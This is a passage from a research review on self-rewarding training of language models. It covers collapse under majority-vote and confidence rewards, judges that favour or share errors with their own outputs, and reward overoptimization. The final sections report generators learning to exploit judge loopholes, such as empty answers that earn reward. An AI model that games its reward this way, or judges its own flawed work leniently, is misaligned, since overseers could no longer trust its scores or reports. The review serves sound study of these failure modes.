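Fu and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if the model gives its likeliest answer a probability of one half or less, the range in which greedy decoding can miss that answer. They prove that, on the hardest problems, any method that makes a single update has a failure rate of at least about

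$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Here |Π| is the number of models that training could choose from, and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors in n and κ₀. If the starting model is so unsure that κ₀ is comparable to n, one round can't reliably make it confident.

For T rounds they prove an upper bound. Call a prompt unsettled if the final model gives its own likeliest answer a probability of 1 − δ or less, where δ is small. With high probability, and again up to logarithmic factors,

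$$\text{unsettled share} \;\lesssim\; \frac{S+I_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad S=\frac{1}{\sqrt c}, \qquad I_T=\sqrt{\kappa_0}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Only the term I_T depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With 10,000 prompts per round and c = 0.04, it shrinks by a factor of about 4.6 each round.

The proof needs several assumptions. The first is realizability, which means that training can reach a model that solves the objective exactly. The second is a minimum confidence c above zero, so that the model gives its most likely answer a probability of at least c on every prompt in every round. The third is a positive margin γ, the smallest difference in log-probability between the most likely answer and the runner-up across all prompts and rounds. In the example, this margin starts at log(0.40/0.35), about 0.13. Nobody can check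 c or γ in advance, because they depend on models that training hasn't yet produced.

The bound also requires the movement penalty β to be no more than about 1/√n. For n = 10,000 that limit is 0.01, and at that value an exact update would raise each probability to roughly the 100th power. One such update would put almost all the probability on a single answer for each of the two example prompts, so in this theory the later rounds mainly correct estimation errors.

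Despite the exponential decay, extra rounds can at most halve the bound. Because c is a minimum that includes the starting model, κ₀ can't be larger than 1/c, so the term that disappears is never larger than the 1/√c term that remains. The bound is also nearly useless for long texts. If no token in a 300-token answer has a probability above 0.9, the whole answer has a probability below 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the bound becomes informative only at about 50 trillion prompts per round.

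The theorem's most important limit is that it guarantees only confidence. Prompts A and B have the same set of probabilities, so κ, c and γ are identical for both, and the theorem guarantees the same confidence on each. But the model becomes confident in the right answer on A and in a wrong one on B. The guarantee extends to true quality only on prompts where the final model's most likely answer is right.

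That answer doesn't have to be the one the starting model considered most likely. A model that answered "42" to every question with certainty would have a κ of exactly 1 and satisfy the bound. Fu and colleagues' result guards against only one kind of failure, a model that stays unsure of its answers, though they describe it as a safeguard against collapse and an explanation of why self-rewarding works. The result also doesn't directly cover the loop that Yuan and colleagues ran, which used a prompted judge's written scores as rewards.

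### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority voting avoids the problem with long texts because it compares only final answers, so differently worded solutions count together. Each solution earns a reward of one if its answer matches the most common one and zero otherwise. He et al. show that the exact solution for one round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^{1/β}. They prove that repeated training converges to the initial majority answer, provided the majority never changes and each update makes it more likely.

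With enough votes, the reward's discrimination (D) is 1 on prompt A. On prompt B, the reward rejects every correct answer and accepts 62% of the wrong ones, so D is −0.62. By Rad and colleagues' rule, wrong answers disappear on A and replace the correct ones on B. With few votes, the average update still favours the answer that is currently most common. *Co-RL* (2026) proves this for questions with two possible answers and notes that tied votes cancel out on average.

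Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 16 problems per step and 32 answers to each. In separate runs, they used 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older problems from the AIME competition, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems. The model's accuracy on three other sets of competition problems roughly doubled at its peak. After training on MATH or AIME, the peak was about as high as when the reward was based on true answers.

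On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with true answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The reward and the distance from the original model jumped at the same time. The collapsed model wrote what looked like random tokens, followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. This earns the highest possible reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Training for more than two passes through MATH led to a similar collapse.

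Shafayat and colleagues found three changes that helped. They could stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on a labelled 1% of DAPO. Taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed, instead of updating them as the model improved, made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented the collapse for three passes, even when they picked those problems by how strongly the model agreed with itself instead of using the true answers.

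### Gains and losses on individual problems

He et al. tested five confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, tuning the settings separately for each. Accuracy rose and later fell in nearly every case. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset.

The rewards failed in different ways. Majority voting and a measure called self-certainty declined slowly. Two rewards based on average confidence per token led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. This reward ranks answers in the same order as the log-probability in Fu and colleagues' theory, but the theory assumes all answers are the same length, so this failure can't occur in it.

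They also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately. Its greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of them and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became surer of the answer it already gave.

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) followed individual problems while three models trained on the majority answers to benchmark questions. The models became more consistent on the 44.5% of problems they could already solve, learned to solve only another 0.7%, and got worse on 21.6%. The losses varied greatly between models. On a 500-problem version of MATH, Llama-3.2-3B got worse on 53.8% of problems, but Qwen3-4B got worse on only 0.8%.

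Llama's overall accuracy on those 500 problems nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two-prompt example shows how both can be true. In the long run, a prompt like A gains 60 points and a prompt like B loses 35, so the average rises as long as fewer than 63% of prompts are like B.

But sharpening each problem separately doesn't explain all the losses. Among the problems that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of the majority votes early in training, and almost none by the last third. If the model had only moved towards its initial majority answer on each problem, the correct answer would have kept its lead on many of them. The proof of convergence assumes that the majority answer never changes, but it changed on these problems.

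Before accuracy fell, the majority answers changed often from step to step and then stopped changing. Lin and colleagues use this pattern as a warning that needs no labels. When the vote is unstable, their method weakens the reward and gives a small reward to common minority answers. Later, it skips many updates on problems where the vote was contested before it settled. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 2 to 5 points higher than with plain majority voting, depending on the model. A stable vote can also mean that the model has settled on the right answer, so the warning doesn't prove there is an error.

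### Why large training sets collapse

He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on random DAPO subsets of different sizes. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. In one run, the model's initial majority answer was wrong on almost all of the 32 training problems, but the model still improved on other competition problems. Apparently it became more confident in general, which helps on problems where its most likely answer is right.

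The effect of size is puzzling if each problem sharpens independently, and so is a collapse to one answer for every problem. Prompt B should end at its own wrong answer, not at one it shares with other prompts. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains both by the fact that all problems share the model's weights. The mathematical model has N problems with two possible answers each. Write p_i for the probability of the first answer to problem i and z_i for its log-odds. With three votes per problem, training changes z_i at the rate

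$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle, \qquad F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The first term is ordinary sharpening towards the current majority, with learning rate η. It weakens as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the training. The second term averages F over all problems and pushes every answer in the same direction, with λ setting how strongly the problems are linked.

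The average is zero if half the problems lean each way, but a small imbalance from random sampling can grow while most problems are undecided, with p between 0.21 and 0.79. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle, which gives the imbalance more time to grow. In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1, every problem started at 62% for its favoured answer, and that answer was right on 80% of problems. Accuracy stayed near 80% with fewer than about 536 problems and fell to chance with more.

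This account fits the remedies that Shafayat and colleagues found. Fixed labels don't change with a shared drift, and most problems on which the model already agrees with itself are outside the range where an imbalance grows.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to tell which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. It never collapsed when its design ruled out a shared push towards one answer, and it collapsed again when Ding added one back. A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because another pattern unrelated to the task came to determine its answers. Predictions made from the network before training were right about the likely outcome in 71% of cases and mostly underestimated the risk. Ding didn't test language models, so developers can't yet use the theory to work out how many problems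 are safe.

### Where a fixed but imperfect judge leads

A separate judge that never changes can bring in information the generator lacks, but its errors still affect where training ends. Feng and colleagues analysed one round of filtering for questions with two possible labels. A fraction p of the generator's labels are wrong, and the judge keeps correct labels with probability φ and wrong ones with probability ψ. With unlimited data, a new model trained on the kept labels becomes perfect if p is below

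$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. The formula is equivalent to asking whether more than half of the kept labels are correct. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones, the threshold is 60% wrong labels. If the generator is wrong 80% of the time, training fails completely even though the judge's discrimination is 0.3.

Rad and colleagues' equation predicts slow improvement for the same judge because reinforcement learning only shifts the generator's existing probabilities. Feng and colleagues train a new classifier, which gives one label per input and so follows the majority in the filtered data. With only two possible labels, all the wrong labels for an input are also the same.

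For repeated rounds, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed linear regression, where the model estimates a list of coefficients θ. In each round it generates data, a fixed judge accepts the points that lie close enough to its own estimate θ_c, and the model refits itself to those points alone. Write d_k for the average squared distance between the model's estimate and the judge's after k rounds. Yi and colleagues prove that

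$$d_k \;\le\; \rho^{2k}\,d_0 + \text{noise}$$

for some ρ below 1. If the number of accepted points keeps growing, the noise term goes to zero and the model converges to the judge's estimate, whatever the truth is. A stricter judge gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

Suppose the true value is 10, the judge's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 8. If each round takes the model halfway to the judge's estimate, it moves to 9.5, 10.25 and 10.63. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 and then 0.25, rises to 0.63 in the third round, and eventually approaches 1. The model is most accurate after the second round, but even the final model is better than the original. A model that started at 10.5 would get worse every round. Over a long run, the judge helps only if its estimate is closer to the truth than the model was at the start.

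Yi and colleagues tested the idea on a generator of handwritten digits trained on only 500 real images. A judge trained on 60,000 real images selected the best 10% of the generator's output for each round of retraining. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.17 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. Judges trained on fewer images led to earlier plateaus or worse images, and retraining without a judge degraded the images severely.

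In another experiment, a small language model was retrained on its own news summaries for 15 rounds, and its scores rose and then levelled off. The filter compared each summary with a human-written one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an imperfect language model is the judge. Unlike regression, writing also usually has no single correct set of parameters.

The theorem requires θ_c to stay fixed. If the judge's estimate were always the model's own current estimate, the filter would accept errors equally on both sides of that estimate, so it would not pull the model towards the truth or away from it.

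## Errors shared by judge and generator

A model that judges its own answers can make two kinds of error that look alike in reported results. It can favor an answer because it wrote it or because it sounds like something it would write. It can also overlook a mistake that it would make itself. Researchers often call both self-preference, since either can lead the judge to pick its own answer over another model's better one. In a training loop, however, overlooking shared mistakes does harm, while favoring its own style or answers often doesn't.

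### Why a bonus cancels and a shared error does not

Write the judge's score for one of its own answers as

$$s(y) = u(y) + b + e(y)$$

where u(y) is true quality, b is a constant bonus for the judge's own work, and e(y) is an error that depends on the particular answer. A preference pair depends only on the difference between two scores. When both answers come from the judge's own model, that difference is

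$$s(y_1)-s(y_2) = u(y_1)-u(y_2)+e(y_1)-e(y_2)$$

and the bonus has gone, just as adding the same amount to every score leaves preference pairs unchanged. Reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the bonus too.

The bonus a judge gives the model's own answers matters when the two answers have different authors, for example when a developer pairs the model's answers with human ones. If the model's answer deserves 3.5 and the human's deserves 3.8, a bonus of half a point raises the model's score to 4.0 and reverses the label. The bonus can also do harm when the judge accepts or rejects each answer against a fixed standard. If most correct answers already pass, it mainly lets through more wrong ones.

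Suppose the judge checks an answer by solving the question again and accepts the answer if the results match. On one question, the generator is correct 35% of the time, misreads the question 50% of the time and makes a slip 15% of the time. A judge with the same weights produces the same mix of results. An unrelated judge is also correct 35% of the time, but half of its results are wrong answers that the generator never gives.

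| Answer | Generator's share | Same-weights judge accepts | Unrelated judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Misreading | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Slip | 15% | 15% | 5% |

The two judges are equally good at answering the question, but discrimination is −0.07 for the judge that shares the generator's weights and 0.26 for the unrelated judge. When a correct answer is compared with a misreading and the judge accepts only one of them, the same-weights judge picks the correct answer 35% of the time and the unrelated judge picks it 83% of the time. The same-weights judge in effect squares each answer's probability, as a confidence reward does.

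Real judges do better than this because they also read the working, where a mistake may be easier to see than to avoid. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a model's explicit check of its answer with the average log-probability of that answer. On a set of science questions, the check ranked correct answers above wrong ones about 77% of the time for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 89% for one with 7 billion. Ranking by log-probability was right about 56% of the time for both. The benefit of the check varied between model families. The measure also compares answers to different questions, so some of the benefit may come from telling easy questions from hard ones.

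### Recognizing one's own writing

Early work concentrated on the bonus that models give their own outputs. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles and then compare their own summaries with summaries by the other models and by people. They could detect overrating without human ratings. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance, the two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least one model overrates its own summary. The total was above 100% for every pair of models.

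In a test by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After fine-tuning on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and their preference for those summaries rose with their accuracy. The researchers also swapped the author labels. On one of two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labeled with their own name, but the other dataset showed no clear effect. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

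If models favor their own answers because they recognize them, hiding who wrote each answer should reduce the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles. Each model chose an option and explained its choice. A model then judged its own answer against another model's, and Mahbub and Feng looked at the cases where the judge's own option was wrong and the other was right.

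Researchers first replaced two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. This modestly improved the judges' accuracy. For four of the judges, accuracy in these cases started between 27% and 61% and rose by 3 to 7 points. The changes hardly affected judges that had written neither answer, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so the gain seems to come from disguising the author. Changing two words surely leaves other clues to authorship, so this is a low estimate of how much style matters.

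Mahbub and Feng next had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both explanations were in the judge's own style. By their reasoning, this should have improved the results further, but the judges chose their own wrong answers more often than before. They conclude that once style no longer separates the answers, the judge picks the one it agrees with. This part of the experiment is the closest to self-training, where both answers always have the same style. The judge's preference for its own style then applies to both answers, leaving the shared error. Paraphrasing could also have weakened some of the correct explanations, which would also lead judges to choose their own wrong answers more often.

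A model can favor its own wrong answers without recognizing them as its own. Mistral-Small-24B correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time, but it chose its own wrong answer over a correct one in 73% of cases.

### Are strong models simply better?

A model that solves nearly every problem should prefer its own solutions, and a study without an answer key can mistake this preference for bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and code, and examined pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. Each of the 11 judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models.

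The objection was largely right. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a competition mathematics problem, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because its answer was rarely the wrong one. When their own answers were wrong, stronger models tended to prefer them more often than weaker models did, at least in mathematics and factual questions.

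The 86% could still arise either because the judge favours its own answers or because a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to judge anyone's solution to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, authorship doesn't explain its votes. They repeated four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and found that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. GPT-4's preference for its own inferior news summaries disappeared, since it favoured other models' inferior summaries even more.

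Some of the effect remained, particularly in larger Qwen models. On the factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 percentage points more than for the substitutes. Using only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge gave similar but noisier results, so a shared final answer doesn't explain the difference.

This result is good news for leaderboard comparisons but much less reassuring for self-training, because the 90% that Roytburg and colleagues subtract consists of votes for wrong answers on questions the judge itself got wrong. A model that judges its own answers will encounter such questions in training. When its answers to a prompt include both right and wrong ones, these votes label the wrong answer as the preferred one, regardless of who the judge thinks wrote it.

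Self-preference also appears in models that write weak answers, so answer quality can't explain it there. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than outside judges did. The Qwen judges wrote the weakest answers and almost never won, but each still ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

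### Checking one requirement at a time

A judge might be fairer if it answered narrow questions instead of comparing whole answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with 12 models, each acting as both generator and judge. On programming problems, the judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass a particular unit test. Running the test gave the true answer. The table shows how often judges predicted a pass when the program failed the test.

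| Judge | Its own programs | Unrelated models' programs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, the best of the 12. Its false-positive rate was 2% on other models' programs but 38% on its own, and the second rate is the one that matters for a self-training loop. Gemma missed half of all failures whether it or another model wrote the program, so its ratio of 1.0 doesn't make it a good judge.

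GPT-5 also wrote the best programs, so its few failures may have been unusually subtle. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how accurately all 12 judges assessed them. Within most groups, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15. They also compared GPT-5 with three other strong models one at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed, and found ratios between 5 and 12. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was much less stable, ranging from about 1 to 8 across groups.

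On medical conversations, the same kind of control removed more of the effect. The researchers had no true answers for these conversations, so they used the majority verdict of five models. When they compared each judge only with generators of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.54 to 1.38, and Qwen 3 235B's from 1.12 to just below 1. The two Llama judges judged their own answers more harshly than other models' answers throughout.

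These controls account for difficulty, but they can't separate a judge's preference for its own output from an error it shares with the generator. If GPT-5 misreads a specification when it writes a program, it may misread it again when it checks the program, while another model that failed the same test made a different mistake. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own. This difference points towards shared errors because it is hard to explain as self-preference.

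The bonus also seems to vary. On the programming problems, nine judges had an average ratio of 1.88 for programs they recognized as their own and 0.72 for their own programs that they didn't recognize. If only the most recognizable answers get the bonus, it does not cancel when both answers have the same author. It would favour the generator's most typical style, and training could then make that style more common.

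### Whether more reasoning helps

Careful reasoning before the verdict should expose some errors. Chen and colleagues found that judges with longer written reasoning were less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit once they applied their control, and several Qwen models became more biased.

Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two judges checking simple formatting instructions, such as avoiding commas. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92%, but its ratio also rose, from about 1 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed near 1.5 at every setting, but the estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no bias. A judge's ratio can rise even if it passes no more of its own failures than before, because it may catch more of other models' errors while still missing its own. One would expect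 this if reasoning helps a judge catch slips but leads it to repeat its own misunderstandings.

### How much errors overlap across models

Using a different model as judge helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the generator. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, two wrong models gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

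Models overlapped more when they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Among the 71 models, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate. For two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts an agreement rate of about 74%. Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a good model gets the straightforward ones right, and those it still misses may have one very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

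Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the judge and generator both get 56 right, only the generator gets 4 right, only the judge gets 24 right, and both miss 16. If their wrong answers match on 60% of those 16, the judge credits the generator with 65.6 correct answers instead of the true 60. If they match on a third, it credits the generator with 61.3. The judges in the study inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves in this way, especially related models, and marked down more accurate ones. A generator trained on such marks would also learn to give up the 4 answers that only it had right, because the judge marks them wrong.

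Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a formula that corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is how often two models choose the same option, computed from the probabilities they give to each option, and c_exp is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. With four options, two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree about 81% of the time. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 90% of the time, κ is about 0.46. Across popular models, κ rose with capability.

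Nine judges also marked free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. With accuracy held constant, the marks a judge gave a model still correlated with the judge's similarity to that model, at 0.35 to 0.65. Preventing a model from judging its own answers therefore doesn't rule out other judges that make the same mistakes.

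Judges also share errors with each other. Pombal and colleagues looked at unit tests that every generator had failed, where the correct verdict is always "fail". Five judges from different families still agreed more than chance would predict about which of the failing programs to pass. The agreement was weak (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but a majority vote can't remove errors that the judges share.

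### Self-checking against checking by another family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared how models check their own answers, answers from models in the same family and answers from models in other families. They tested 21 models on nine kinds of task, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. They measured the gap from filtering, but gave it a different name.

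Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but a slightly smaller share from other families. In a subset of 12 models, judges were also more likely to accept wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own.

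The averages somewhat overstate the advantage of outside judges. Filtering helps most when a generator is often wrong, and a strong model that checks other families' answers will often be judging weaker generators. But this doesn't explain the false-positive rates, which are measured only on wrong answers.

Song and colleagues found that the relative benefit of self-filtering grew with model scale, but the strongest models in this comparison gained almost nothing from it. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while writing an answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. If a model corrects the errors it can detect as it writes, the errors left in its final answer are ones it can't detect, so a second check by the same model would be of little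 use.

Reinforcement learning made Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking answers from other model families, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. The reward in that training didn't come from the models' own judgements, so the result doesn't show how a self-rewarding loop would change how often they accept their own wrong answers.

### Preferences that spread through training data

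Two models can also be related because one was trained on the other's text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained small student models on the answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. If a student wins 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other student's teacher judges, its average is 50%, and its win rate under its own teacher is 24% above that average. The leakage score is this excess, averaged over both students.

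| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data from a model that had learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data from a model that had learned from the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows come closest to repeated rounds of self-training. One student trained on the judge's text, and a second student trained on the first student's text. The judge favoured the second student almost as much as the first. These figures come from GPT-4o and Gemini, but between GPT-4o and Llama the score was close to zero.

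The judges couldn't tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier could identify the student from the answers 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score between the GPT and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Leakage also depended on the training method. When the students learned through DPO from the large models' choices between two answers, the score was only 5.2%. That fits the cancellation argument, since a preference pair teaches only the differences between its two answers, while ordinary fine-tuning copies the teacher's whole writing style. Leakage was lowest on mathematical questions and highest on subjective ones, such as writing requests.

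### What shared weights add

Even unrelated models share many errors, presumably because they learn from similar text. Models from the same family share more, and having the same weights increases the overlap further. GPT-5 wrongly passed about 2% of the failures of unrelated models, 22% of those of its relative GPT-oss-120B and 38% of its own. Lu and colleagues found the same order in the gains from filtering. But the order doesn't always hold, as GPT-oss-120B's leniency towards GPT-5 shows.

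In all of those measurements, the judges marked finished answers and no generator learned from the verdicts. Li and colleagues did train models, but used the judges' marks only to evaluate them afterwards. Goel and colleagues came closer to a training loop by fine-tuning a stronger model on a weaker model's labels in 180 runs. The stronger model improved more when the two were less similar. However, each run was a single round, and the weaker model supplied answers instead of comparisons.

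A different judge can also be worse. Meta-Rewarding tried a larger reward model that performed worse, probably because it gave higher scores to long answers. Its errors may have been independent of the generator's, but they were easy to exploit.

If the judge and generator keep sharing weights over several rounds, an update that makes a misreading more common in the answers can also make the judge more willing to accept it. Using a frozen copy as the judge avoids this further effect. How much the effect adds per round is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing three judges over several rounds, all equally accurate at the start: the generator itself, a related model and an unrelated model. None of these studies made that comparison.

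## How training against a judge makes wrong answers more convincing

Judges and generators share errors before training begins. These errors matter more as training continues, because each update makes high-scoring answers more common, including those the judge overrates. After enough rounds, the generator may mostly write answers that the judge misjudges, even if the judge was right about most of the generator's answers at the start.

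### Overestimates gather at the top

Suppose a judge's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error that averages zero, and that quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point. If training uses the highest-scoring of 16 answers, that answer scores about 2.5 points above the overall average, but its true quality is only about 1.25 points above average. The other 1.25 points are the judge's error, which averages zero across all the answers but not among the selected ones.

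Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If true quality X and the error Z are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where μ is the average quality. Errors of this kind waste part of the selection, but expected quality still rises with the score.

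Selection lowers quality when the highest scores go to bad answers. Suppose 1% of a generator's answers use a trick that earns a 10 from the judge, although their true quality is 2. The other answers have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge scores them perfectly. The judge's average error over all answers is only 0.08 points. The table shows what happens when software keeps the highest-scoring of several answers.

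| Answers to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 16 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 8.6 | 4.8 |
| 256 | 9.8 | 2.4 |

A set of 16 answers usually contains no trick answer, so a good ordinary answer wins. A set of 64 has a 47% chance of containing at least one trick answer, and a trick answer wins whenever one is present.

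Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall, which they called overoptimization, in reward models. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters and used its labels to train smaller reward models. Then they optimized GPT-3 models against the smaller ones, either by picking the best of n answers or by reinforcement learning. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

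$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α describes the early gain and β how quickly the small model's errors use it up. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose that formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty worked only like stopping early, since quality at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it.

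### From reward models to DPO and data limits

DPO can overoptimize even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's comparisons. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

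Gao and colleagues had no clear law for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one for a simplified setting in which the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true quality, Δ, is limited by

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

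Here K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit but gives the generator more room to exploit errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The highest quality the researchers could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Growth is slow either way. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

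This suggests that repeated training against a fixed judge is likely to go badly, because the generator can move further from the original model every round while the judge learns nothing new. But Aouad and colleagues only selected and reweighted finished answers, without training a generator. Their formula also requires a count of comparisons, which doesn't exist for a prompted language model because its ability to judge comes from its general training.

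### Which errors the generator finds

A generator can exploit a judge's error only if it sometimes writes an answer that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether this makes reward hacking predictable. For each of 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer, they multiplied how often the generator writes it by how often the judge accepts it, and called the product its exposure. If the judge accepts one kind 90% of the time but the generator writes it once in 10,000 answers, training rewards it 9 times per 100,000 answers. If the judge accepts another kind only 30% of the time but the generator writes it once in 100 answers, training rewards it 300 times per 100,000.

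Researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, with language models as judges. Some judges accepted empty answers even though they were shown the correct one. The Qwen model came to exploit such an error in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer with the highest exposure took over first in all 12, while the kind that the judge accepted most often did so in only six. Testing the judge alone can therefore misidentify the weakness that the model will exploit first.

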